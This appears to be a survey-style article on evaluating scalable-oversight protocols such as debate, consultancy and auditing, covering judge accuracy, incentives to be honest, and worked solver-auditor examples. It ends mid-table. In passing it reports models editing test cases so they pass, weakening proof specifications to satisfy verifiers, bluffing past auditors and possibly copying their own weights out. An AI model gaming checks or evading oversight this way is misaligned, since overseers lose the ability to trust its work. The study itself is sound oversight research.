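# Judging AI oversight protocols as institutions: accuracy, incentives and improvement over time

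## Oversight protocols and two ways of judging them

An oversight protocol is a set of rules by which a judge gets help from AI systems and decides what to believe or reward. The judge is a person, or an AI model weaker than the systems under supervision. The participants are the AI systems that argue, trade, audit or answer under the rules, and the designer is whoever writes the rules and sets the rewards. Researchers study these protocols as part of scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires.

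Developers can train a model most easily when a computer can check the result, such as a numerical answer or a program that must pass tests. Many tasks cannot be checked this way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that completes a research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many choices that have more than one defensible answer, and it has to follow rules that are not written into the task, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished work directly. Poor supervision also does harm. Li and colleagues note that models in slightly misconfigured coding environments often cheat by editing the test cases so that they always pass, and that some of these models went on to behave dishonestly in settings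 unrelated to code.

### A proof too long to check

Suppose an AI system delivers a four-hundred-page proof, or a program of similar length, and claims it is correct. The judge can follow any single step but does not have time to check them all, and must accept or reject the whole.

Software can check a proof written in a formal language, which removes much of the work, but the judge may still be mistaken about what the formal statement means. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a study of AI-written programs that come with machine-checked proofs, acknowledges that mechanical checks cannot show a specification to be "about the right thing". *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes the same gap in translating ordinary mathematics into formal statements. AI auditors reading the review documents found both harmless slips of convention and hidden assumptions that the original text never stated, and they left the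 hard cases to a human expert. The checking code can also be wrong. For *Veritas* (2026), researchers had an AI system audit the official checking code of 82 public agent tasks, about 43,000 lines in all, and confirmed at least one fault in 27 of the tasks by running a counterexample.

So the judge needs help, and the systems able to give it are about as capable as the one that wrote the proof. Their training may reward them for being convincing, whether or not they are right. An oversight protocol therefore sets rules for who speaks, who answers, and what earns a reward.

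### Four protocols

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before the judge. One defends the 400-page proof and the other attacks it. Each narrows the dispute to a smaller piece of the other's argument, until they reach a step that the judge can check unaided without reading the rest of the proof.

In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer while the judge questions it. The judge can ask why a lemma holds, but no rival system points out errors in the explanation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in roughly the same position.

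In market making, which Hubinger proposed in *AI safety via market making* (2020), one model forecasts what the judge will finally believe about the proof. A second model looks for the argument that would move the judge furthest from that forecast. The process repeats until the forecasts settle.

In auditing, one AI system produces the work and another inspects it for errors. Designs differ in what happens after the auditor flags an error. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the auditor decides whether to send an answer on to a more expensive procedure, which could itself be a debate. *Veritas* used a second model to try to refute each of the auditor's findings. Of 723 alleged faults, 158 survived, which gives some idea of how much a judge would have to sort through with only the auditor's reports to go on.

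Most evidence on these protocols comes from theory and laboratory experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. The closest example may be a training method that Li and colleagues mention, in which one model criticises a mathematical proof and another criticises that criticism.

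### Technique or institution

One way to judge a protocol is to treat it as a technique, like a blood test, and measure its accuracy on questions with known answers. The usual measure is judge accuracy, the share of test questions on which the judge ends with the right answer. Bowman and colleagues developed one such experimental design, "sandwiching", from an earlier proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The experimenter picks a task at which the model is better than an ordinary person but worse than an expert, lets non-experts work with the model, and brings in experts only at the end to grade the result. In a first trial, hired participants questioned an unreliable chat assistant about exam questions and long stories. With its help they beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. Such experiments quickly give researchers comparable numbers from today's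 models. But Bowman and colleagues note that prompting a model to debate only approximates debate, because the full protocol requires training the two sides against each other.

That remark points towards the other view, which treats a protocol as an institution in the sense used by the economic historian Douglass North. In *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (1992), North wrote that institutions are "the rules of the game in a society", and that firms, parties and other organisations are the players. Organisations invest in whichever skills bring the highest returns under those rules, whether in piracy or in production. North counted enforcement as part of the institution, so a rule that nobody enforces is a different institution from the same rule backed by a court.

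For the long proof, this means that we can't tell how accurate debate is from its rules alone. If the judge tends to favour fluent explanations, debaters who train under that judge will learn fluency, and a score from before the training won't apply to them. North also thought that an institution should do more than produce good results at one moment. It should reward people for acquiring knowledge and trying new methods, and it should weed out errors. The corresponding quantity for an oversight protocol is the incentive to improve, which is what a participant gains under the rules by developing a better way to find or check the truth. A debater that discovers a faster way to locate broken lemmas might win more debates, or might gain nothing because the judge cannot tell its objections from bluster.

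A training experiment with verified code shows models responding to incentives. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), models learned to write programs along with proofs that a verifier could check. Two shortcuts satisfied the verifier: weakening the specification, or inserting a construct that makes the verifier accept a step without proof. The designers added an audit that overrode the verifier and turned the bonus for such submissions into a penalty. In runs with the 35-billion-parameter model, audit failures fell to near zero on two tasks and to 0.4% of submissions on a third. The models changed what they submitted, while the verifier stayed the same. However, the proof check relies on a list of forbidden constructs, so a shortcut missing from the list would still be rewarded.

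### A training method and a check need different tests

The two views disagree partly because people want protocols for two different jobs. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes a training method, which should make honesty the best policy for the model, from an inference-time mechanism, which is used after training and should catch the model when it says something false. Debate can be used for either job.

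Suppose the judge in the running example errs on 5% of proofs, and every error involves the same subtle misuse of one lemma. Someone who uses the protocol to check a single proof has about a one in twenty chance of getting a wrong verdict, and may find that acceptable. But a developer who uses the verdicts as training rewards over a hundred thousand proofs is rewarding the model for misusing the lemma. If misusing it is easier than proving things properly, the model will do it more often, and the error rate will rise above 5%. Conversely, a judge who is often unsure is a poor check on a single proof, but could still push training in the right direction by giving honest proofs a small, consistent advantage.

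Evaluating a protocol as a check requires measuring the judge's accuracy on the kind of work the judge will actually see. Evaluating it as a training method requires measuring how much it rewards honesty and examining how models behave after training on it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring the reward for honesty with the agent score difference, which is the reward for arguing for the true answer minus the reward for arguing for the false one. Some experimenters now specify which use they are studying. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate as a source of reward labels and treats help to a human judge as a separate matter.

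### Mechanism design in a small example

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that self-interested participants produce a wanted outcome. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2007 economics award explains that Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field, defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every set of messages. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. Rules are incentive compatible when honest and obedient behaviour is each participant's best choice. Obedience matters because AI agents act as well as report. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) want rules that also deter an agent from misreporting what it is and then ignoring its instructions.

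Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an incentive towards a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. Saying that an AI system "gains" from a behaviour therefore need not imply that it wants anything.

The model of a solver and an auditor is small enough to work through with invented numbers. The solver writes proofs and gains 1 point for an honest proof or an uninspected bluff. It loses 3 points for an inspected bluff. Every bluff also gains it 1 extra point, inspected or not, because plausible nonsense takes less effort to write. The auditor loses 1 point for each inspection and gains 5 for each bluff it catches. For simplicity, an inspection always reveals whether a proof is honest.

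If the auditor inspects a share *q* of the proofs, a bluff earns the solver 2 − 4*q* on average, and honesty earns 1. The two are equal at *q* = 1/4. If the solver bluffs on a share *b* of the proofs, an inspection earns the auditor 5*b* − 1 on average, which is zero at *b* = 1/5. In equilibrium, the solver bluffs on one proof in five and the auditor inspects one in four, because at these rates neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. As a result, 15% of all proofs are bluffs that go undetected.

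A designer who dislikes that 15% might raise the penalty, or might pay the auditor more for a catch.

| Rewards | Solver bluffs | Auditor inspects | Bluffs that get through, of all proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| Penalty for a caught bluff raised from 3 to 7 | 20% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Auditor's reward for a catch raised from 5 to 10 | 10% | 25% | 7.5% |

The harsher penalty makes matters slightly worse, because it lets the auditor inspect less often while the solver bluffs just as much as before. A test of the auditor on a fixed set of proofs would give a perfect score in all three rows, because this auditor never misses a bluff that it inspects. A tester could measure the whole arrangement after the players have adapted, but the result would hold only for those rewards.

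None of the three arrangements is incentive compatible, since the solver does as well by bluffing as by honest work. If the designer required the auditor to inspect 30% of proofs, a bluff would earn 0.8 on average and honest work would earn 1, so the solver would do best to stop bluffing. But the auditor would then catch nothing and lose 1 on every inspection, so the designer would have to reward inspection itself or plant errors for the auditor to find. Training also may not lead to an equilibrium even when one exists. Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards as training proceeds because they found that learning agents generally don't settle into the equilibrium in their model.

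### Where the institutional view comes from

No established school holds the institutional view in the form given here. Its parts come from North, from mechanism design, and from several alignment authors who use similar words for different things. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises a related open question about debate: under what assumptions do debate protocols fail when the AI systems choose strategically what to reveal? Drexler's "open agency" model resembles an oversight protocol in that generative models produce a range of proposals and other models critique them.

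The label "institutional" can mislead because papers use it for different things. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, also builds on North, but the institution in that paper consists of modules competing for resources inside a single AI system. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, mean groups of deployed agents under monitoring and sanctions. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, take the courtroom as a template and argue that it works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. This fits poorly with North's view that it matters a good deal what the people in the roles have learned to do.

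The analogy with human institutions is also limited because the designer of an oversight protocol can retrain the participants, whereas a legislature can change the law but not the citizens. Bergemann and colleagues also point out that raising an AI agent's reward need not cost any money. The designer therefore has tools that North's lawmakers lacked. But if a judge makes systematic mistakes, training can turn them into habits of the participants far faster than a badly drafted law changes a society.

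## What judge accuracy on a benchmark measures

Most of the evidence on debate comes from one experimental design. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, with people in every role. Later experimenters replaced the debaters, and often the judge, with AI models but kept most of the steps.

### The standard experiment

The experimenter starts with questions that have an answer key. Michael and colleagues took theirs from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. They kept only hard questions about science-fiction stories and paired each right answer with the most tempting wrong one.

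The experimenter then gives the participants information that the judge lacks. Here the debaters could read the whole story, about 28,000 characters on average, and the judge could read only the passages they quoted. General knowledge doesn't help with invented stories, so the judge had to rely on the debaters.

One debater is randomly assigned to argue for the right answer and the other for the wrong one. They write opening statements without seeing each other's, then take turns, and the judge may ask questions. A turn can be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marks as genuine. After every round, the judge gives a probability for each answer and decides whether to continue the debate.

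Michael and colleagues ranked judges and debaters on leaderboards. A judge who put probability *p* on the right answer after *t* extra rounds scored log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, which rewarded judges for reporting their doubts honestly and for stopping when another round wouldn't help. Debaters scored log₂ of the probability the judge gave their side.

Finally, the experimenter counts correct verdicts and compares the count with a baseline. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as such a baseline. In their version, the expert must defend the wrong answer in half the sessions and gets twice the space per turn, so that the judge can read as much as in a debate.

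With people as the experts, judges reached 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy. With GPT-4 as the expert, they reached 78% and 80%, which is no real difference. Unlike accuracy, the leaderboard score penalized extra rounds and gave larger penalties for confident mistakes. A judge who said "50%" at the outset and stopped would have scored −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, but the averages in the other three conditions ran from −1.16 to −1.24, because judges lost more points through confident mistakes and extra rounds than they gained from right answers.

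### Stronger debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question and found a clear advantage for debate with AI debaters too.

| Experiment | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human experts, human judges | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 experts, human judges | not measured | 80% | 78% |
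| Khan and colleagues: AI experts, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI experts, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The debates in the second and third rows differ more in their debaters than in their rules, which are only slightly different. Khan and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, and had it write 16 versions of each argument. A second model then picked the most persuasive version.

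Khan and colleagues also varied the debaters' skill. They ran a tournament and gave each debater an Elo rating, the system used in chess, in which a player with a 200-point lead is expected to win about 76% of the time. Every debater did better when arguing for the right answer, and more persuasive debaters gained a larger advantage from it. Judge accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive. In consultancy it fell, because selecting for persuasiveness helped consultants more when they were defending a wrong answer.

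The finding that judges are more accurate when debaters are more persuasive is the most encouraging result in the literature, but it seems to depend on the task. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on nine sets of questions, including some on mathematics, logic and images. Judges were still more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but the effect was small. Picking the best of four drafts raised a debater's rating but didn't noticeably improve the verdicts.

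Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. When the debaters had an article the judge couldn't see, debate made all but the weakest judge more accurate, though judges who read the article themselves did better still. When the judge and debaters had the same information, debate gave little or no benefit to judges weaker than the debaters. Much of debate's success on QuALITY may therefore come from giving quotations to a judge who lacks the text, whereas a judge facing a 400-page proof has the text but lacks the time or skill to check it.

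### The trouble with consultancy as a baseline

Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on all nine of their tasks, but they call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

Suppose a consultant defends the right answer in half its sessions and the wrong one in the other half. If it convinces the judge in a fraction *a* of the first group and a fraction *b* of the second, judge accuracy is 1/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2. With *a* at 90% and *b* at 80%, accuracy is 55%. If the consultant is equally convincing on both sides, accuracy is 50%, even if it could answer every question correctly itself. So as models get better at defending wrong answers, debate's lead over consultancy can grow even if judges are no more accurate with debate than before.

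Suppose the same consultant chooses its own answer and is right 84% of the time, as Kenton and colleagues' consultants were on text questions with no hidden article. If *a* and *b* stay the same, judge accuracy rises to about 79%. A debate protocol with 76% accuracy would then beat consultancy by 21 points when the consultant's answer is assigned, but lose by about 3 points when the consultant chooses.

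The second version, open consultancy, is closer to how people use AI systems. Kenton and colleagues compared it with an open form of debate, in which one debater picks its answer and the other must oppose it. On questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate with open consultancy. But when the AI system had picked a wrong answer, judges noticed much more often in open debate. So which protocol has the higher average accuracy depends on how often the AI system is wrong, which will vary between models.

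The consultant is forced to lie because Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, where a model may learn to sound right to people who can't tell whether it is right. That makes it a reasonable comparison for a designer who fears deception. Open consultancy is the better comparison for a designer who wants to know what debate adds to ordinary practice, and it is hard to beat. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy.

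### Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses open consultancy as its baseline and hides no information from the judge. One model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defends its solution. In the debate condition, the same model also acts as a critic, saying whether it agrees with the solution and arguing its case. A weaker model then labels the solution correct or incorrect. The experiments covered 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, with five pairings of debater and judge.

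They scored the judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 score for the label "incorrect" combines the share of solutions labelled incorrect that really are incorrect with the share of incorrect solutions that receive the label. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 41%.

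Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and had no measurable effect in the other two. A simpler prompt for the judge cut one of the gains from 14 points to 7. In the three pairings that improved, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions but rejected about as many right ones as before. When the labels serve as training rewards, accepting fewer wrong solutions is more valuable than rejecting fewer right ones.

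The successful pairings differed from the others in having a critic that was better at spotting wrong solutions than the judge was alone, and a judge that checked what the critic said. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of the consultancy verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, that fell to 16–31%, and the judge mostly summarised what it had read. There were only five pairings, and neither condition held in two of them, so the data can't show which condition matters more.

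The rebuttals had no measurable benefit. Judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases. Someone who wants one label for each answer can therefore ask a critic for a single message and skip the remaining rounds.

In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 also came within 3 points of the critic's. The judge had in effect adopted the critic's opinion, so the test largely measured how good and how candid an untrained critic is.

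### What the judge already knows

A high score can also come from the judge's own knowledge. Recchia and colleagues re-examined the transcripts of Bowman and colleagues' "sandwiching" trial, in which people working with a chat assistant had beaten either alone. On the exam questions, people who ended with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest.

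Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and an assistant gets 70% right both on those 40 and on the other 60. The person answers the 40, copies the assistant on the rest, and gets 82 right. That is 12 more than the assistant gets alone, even though the person never checked any of its claims. Once the assistant also knows those 40 answers, the gain disappears, and the person cannot catch its remaining mistakes.

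The evidence for this interpretation is indirect. People may send more messages when a question is hard, which would produce the same pattern. The pattern also didn't appear on the trial's reading-comprehension questions, where nobody could know the answer beforehand and people still gained from the assistant.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, using questions that few people could answer unaided, on law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. In the first, the model alone got 75% right and people who questioned it got 71%. People who also read arguments for both answers did better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong, though not overall. In the second, 106 freelancers saw a model's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They grew more confident in the answer even when it was wrong. About 74% of their final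 answers were right, compared with 73% for ten people who searched without seeing an AI answer.

One remedy is to record the judge's opinion both before and after the debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports such a test on claims about COVID-19. Across 448 debates, human judges' accuracy was 63.2% before the debate and 70.1% after it. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right opinion to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. These switches can't be seen in an accuracy score taken only at the end.

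In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used the same approach on a larger scale. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten developments in science and technology that few people know well, and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides in three short turns. They arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy under consultancy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Part of the gain from debate may reflect the low starting point, since random guessing would also have raised accuracy to 50%.

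AI judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.068), and that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger models had little to gain because the facts were probably in their training data. The contrast in their title concerns improvement. The human judges' final accuracy was almost 30 points below where GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 began, so anyone who wanted only correct verdicts on these statements would have done better to ask GPT-5.2.

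### When accuracy is the right measure

Accuracy is cheap to measure, at least with AI judges. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 AI verdicts, whereas Khan and colleagues needed over a thousand hours of paid work to collect human verdicts. Other researchers can rerun the same questions with a different protocol and compare the results directly. Failures are also easy to see, such as the pairings in which a critic made no difference. The experimenter doesn't need a theory of what the participants are trying to achieve.

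Judge accuracy on a benchmark is the right quantity for some purposes. Suppose a company wants to check answers to tax questions using a fixed debater model and a fixed judge, and tests them on a random sample of its customers' questions. The accuracy *a* on *n* test questions then estimates future accuracy with a standard error of √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). At 80% accuracy on 128 questions, the number Kenton and colleagues drew for each task, the 95% margin is about 7 points either way. A thousand questions would reduce it to 2.5 points.

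Judge accuracy on a benchmark predicts accuracy on future questions only if the participants keep the same weights, instructions and way of choosing among drafts. Future questions also have to resemble the test questions in difficulty, in how often the AI system is wrong about them, and in how much the judge already knows. The answer key has to be sound: Michael and colleagues traced 13% of the mistaken verdicts in human debates to faulty questions. If accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, the experimenter should report the two error rates separately.

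### What stops following once participants train

Participants that train under the protocol are not frozen, so several conclusions that held for the company with the tax questions no longer hold.

A judge's accuracy in these tests may not hold against a trained system that writes its own answers. In the tests, someone else chose the false answer and the debater had to defend it, whereas a trained system can favour falsehoods that persuade the judge. Suppose a judge is right 88% of the time, so that a false answer picked by the experimenter succeeds 12% of the time. If a system can choose among ten false answers to each question, and each has an independent 12% chance of success, then at least one would succeed on 72% of questions, though training may not find them all. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern the average case and not the worst, because their debaters defended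 fixed statements. Michael and colleagues likewise warn that their judges may have done well partly because dishonest debaters missed their best strategies.

The ranking of protocols may also change with the participants' skill. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were as accurate with consultancy as with debate when GPT-4 played the experts, but ten points less accurate with consultancy when skilled people did. Training can make participants more skilled, so it may shift the results of a comparison between untrained participants in either direction.

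The finding that persuasive debaters help the judge is also hard to extend to training. Choosing the best of 16 drafts can only select arguments the model was already fairly likely to write. A trick that appears once in 10,000 drafts will appear in about 0.16% of batches of 16. Over a long training run, the model may produce the trick by chance, win with it, and then use it more often.

A part of the protocol that changes no verdicts in a test may still matter in training. Rebuttals did not help judges when critics had no reward for inventing faults. A critic that is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution does have a reason to invent them, and the proposer's right to reply may be what stops invented faults from being rewarded. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* leaves open the value of rebuttals in training. Similarly, adopting the critic's opinion is a good policy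 for a judge only as long as the critic stays honest.

A poor score before training doesn't show how well a protocol would work after training, either. In 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. Practice might correct this, but an experimenter can find out only by training the debaters and measuring again.

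## Whether honesty pays, and whether it still pays as models get stronger

Training a new set of participants under every candidate protocol would take a lot of compute. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues designed the agent score difference to measure what training would reward participants for, without training them.

### Two runs of the same question

The experimenter takes a question with one true and one false answer and runs the protocol twice. In one run the participant argues for the true answer, and *p*(true) is the probability the judge ends up giving to that answer. In the other run it argues for the false answer, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives to that one. The agent score difference is

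log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

If the judge believes a participant with probability 0.8 when it tells the truth and 0.6 when it lies, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. The judge usually believes this participant either way, but the participant is rewarded slightly more for telling the truth. A difference of zero would mean the rewards are equal, and a negative difference would mean that lying is rewarded more.

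Using the logarithm assumes that the participant's reward is the log of the judge's belief. If the reward is the probability itself, the gap between 0.8 and 0.6 is worth as much as the gap between 0.4 and 0.2. With logs, the second gap is worth 0.69, more than twice as much as the first. An experimenter should therefore use the same reward that training will use.

### A judge who believes everything

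To show how accuracy can mislead, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the participant chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so the judge would have been right just as often. But the judge would also have believed any false answer, so *p*(true) and *p*(false) are both 1 and the score difference is zero.

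Training under such a judge would neither reward nor punish lying, so the model would stay as honest as earlier training had left it unless lying had some other advantage. The extra point that each bluff earned in the solver-and-auditor example would be enough to make training favor lying.

OpenTrust may still be a sensible way to check a single answer from a model that is known to be honest, but its score difference of zero is a reason not to use it for training.

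### Where accuracy and the score difference agree

In simultaneous debate, both debaters write each turn without seeing the other's. If they are copies of the same model, the judge reads the same kind of transcript whichever copy the experimenter calls "the participant". A judge who gives the true answer probability *p* gives the false one 1 − *p*, so the difference between the scores for arguing the true answer and the false one is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This difference rises with *p*, so a protocol that makes the judge more confident in the true answer also gives debaters a stronger incentive to be honest.

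This agreement holds for each question but can fail for averages across questions. A judge that assigns probability 0.6 to the true answer on every question is 100% accurate, with an average score difference of 0.41. A second judge, which assigns 0.99 to the true answer on 80% of questions and 0.3 on the rest, is only 80% accurate, but its average difference is about 3.5. The second judge rewards honesty far more on average, even though it rewards lying on a fifth of the questions.

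In consultancy, the two runs produce different transcripts because the judge hears only one side. To calculate accuracy, the experimenter must decide whether to assign an answer to the consultant or let the consultant choose one. The score difference doesn't depend on that decision. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that results from open consultancy depend heavily on the honesty of current models, which future models may not share.

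The case against the older experiments is weaker for those that assigned answers by coin toss. Accuracy then depends only on how much more convincing the consultant is when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood, as the earlier consultancy example showed. These experiments therefore measured something close to the consultant's incentive to be honest.

### How a reward gap changes behaviour

To predict what a participant would do, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a standard formula for choice under rewards. If *d* is the score difference, the participant argues for the true answer with probability

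*e*^(*d*/β) / (1 + *e*^(*d*/β)).

The temperature β describes how weakly rewards affect behaviour. When β is very high, the participant picks at random, and as β approaches zero, it always picks the answer with the higher reward.

| Score difference | Honest at β = 1 | Honest at β = 0.1 | Honest at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 57% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −0.1 | 48% | 27% | under 0.1% |

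The experimenter has to assume a value for β, but in one common kind of reinforcement learning β has a definite meaning. It is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the model's starting behaviour. The best policy there has nearly the same form, with the odds of honesty equal to the model's starting odds multiplied by *e*^(*d*/β). A model that starts out honest can therefore stay mostly honest when *d* is slightly negative if the penalty is strong, but not if it is weak.

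Under strong optimisation, the sign of the difference matters more than its size. Suppose honesty earns 1 more than lying on 95 questions out of 100, and 1 less on the other five. The average difference is 0.9. At β = 1, the participant is honest about 71% of the time, and most of its lies fall on questions where lying loses. At β = 0.1, it is honest about 95% of the time, but it lies on almost all of the five questions where lying earns more. A designer who looked only at the average would miss this. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest also studying the worst score differences, since a single piece of vulnerable code could let a model copy its own weights out of the developer's systems.

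### The 2025 experiment

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school maths questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible wrong answer to each. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge throughout and tested five agent settings: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one.

| Protocol | What the judge goes on | Average score difference |
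|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | Arguments for both answers | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Unaided judge | The question alone | 1.24 |
| "Propaganda" | One argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | One side, with questions from the judge | 0.28 to 0.37 |

These figures use Brier scores, which are based on squared errors, because logarithmic scores give an infinite penalty when a judge is certain and wrong. In Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' formula, the difference is 2(*p*(true) − *p*(false)), so it can range from −2 to 2. The unaided judge put an average of about 81% on the true answer. With simultaneous debate this rose to about 85%, so debate came first by a modest margin. Neither the number of turns nor whether the debaters wrote at the same time or in sequence made a significant difference.

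The unaided judge works as a baseline because the participant is rewarded only for agreeing with the judge's initial view, much as in supervised learning from the judge's labels. GPT-4o-mini can solve many grade-school problems, so agreeing with it usually means telling the truth. A judge given the 400-page proof might start at 50%, and this reward would then give honesty no advantage.

Consultancy did much worse than Propaganda, a simplified stand-in for training on human ratings, even though the judge hears only one side in both. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the conversation with the consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate. However, they told only the consultants that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct. Running both protocols with the same instructions would show how much of the gap comes from the conversation.

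Using only one judge is also a serious limitation. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges a true general belief about each topic in half the cases and a false one in the other half before showing them debates. Accuracy rose from 50% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, barely changed for GPT-5.2 and fell slightly for Claude Sonnet 4. The ranking of protocols can also change with the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a protocol in which two models work through their disagreement step by step towards a shared answer. With the weakest judge, the collaborative protocol did 6.3% better than debate, but with two stronger judges it did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

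### Extrapolating from five agents

A protocol that rewards honesty in today's models may stop doing so when the models become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues had studied this by comparing judge accuracy with debaters' Elo ratings. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the ratings with the expected agent score, which can be calculated for any protocol. It is the average reward a participant would earn, given how often it argues for each answer:

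*q* log *p*(true) + (1 − *q*) log *p*(false),

where *q* is the probability of choosing the true answer. With the probabilities 0.8 and 0.6 and a temperature of 1, it comes to −0.35. A more persuasive participant gets closer to zero.

They then plotted the score difference against the expected agent score for each agent. The slope was positive in all four versions of debate, which they take as a sign, but not a guarantee, that debate will keep rewarding honesty as models improve.

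In simultaneous debate, part of that slope follows directly from the scoring formulas. With log rewards and a temperature of 1, *q* equals *p*, the judge's belief in the true answer, and the expected agent score becomes *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). When *p* goes from 0.7 to 0.9, the score difference rises from 0.85 to 2.20 and the expected agent score from −0.61 to −0.33. Both quantities depend only on *p* and rise with it once it is above one half, so anything that makes the judge surer of the truth, including luck, will produce an upward slope. A rating from a separate tournament would be a better measure of capability here.

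Slopes estimated from only five agents are weak evidence, as the results for the other protocols show. Consultancy's slope ranged from −7.2 to 6.8, depending on who spoke first and for how many turns. Propaganda had the steepest slope, at 12.1, compared with at most 2.0 for debate. If those lines continued, Propaganda would overtake debate after a rise of about 0.02 in expected agent score, and would reach the maximum possible difference of 2 after a rise of about 0.06. Taking this extrapolation literally would mean choosing something like ordinary training on human ratings for superhuman models, the method debate was meant to improve on.

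### Four games between weaker and stronger models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used more models and studied how often a weaker overseer beats a stronger opponent. They gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as the overseer and one as the side being overseen. The overseer's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(*g*/400)), where *g* is the opponent's rating minus the overseer's. They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes. They treat skill at a game as flat until a player is able enough to play it, then rising linearly with general ability, then flat again once further ability no longer helps.

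| Game | What the overseen side tries to do | Which side gains more from general ability | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide as the one killer among five villagers | Overseer | 13.5% |
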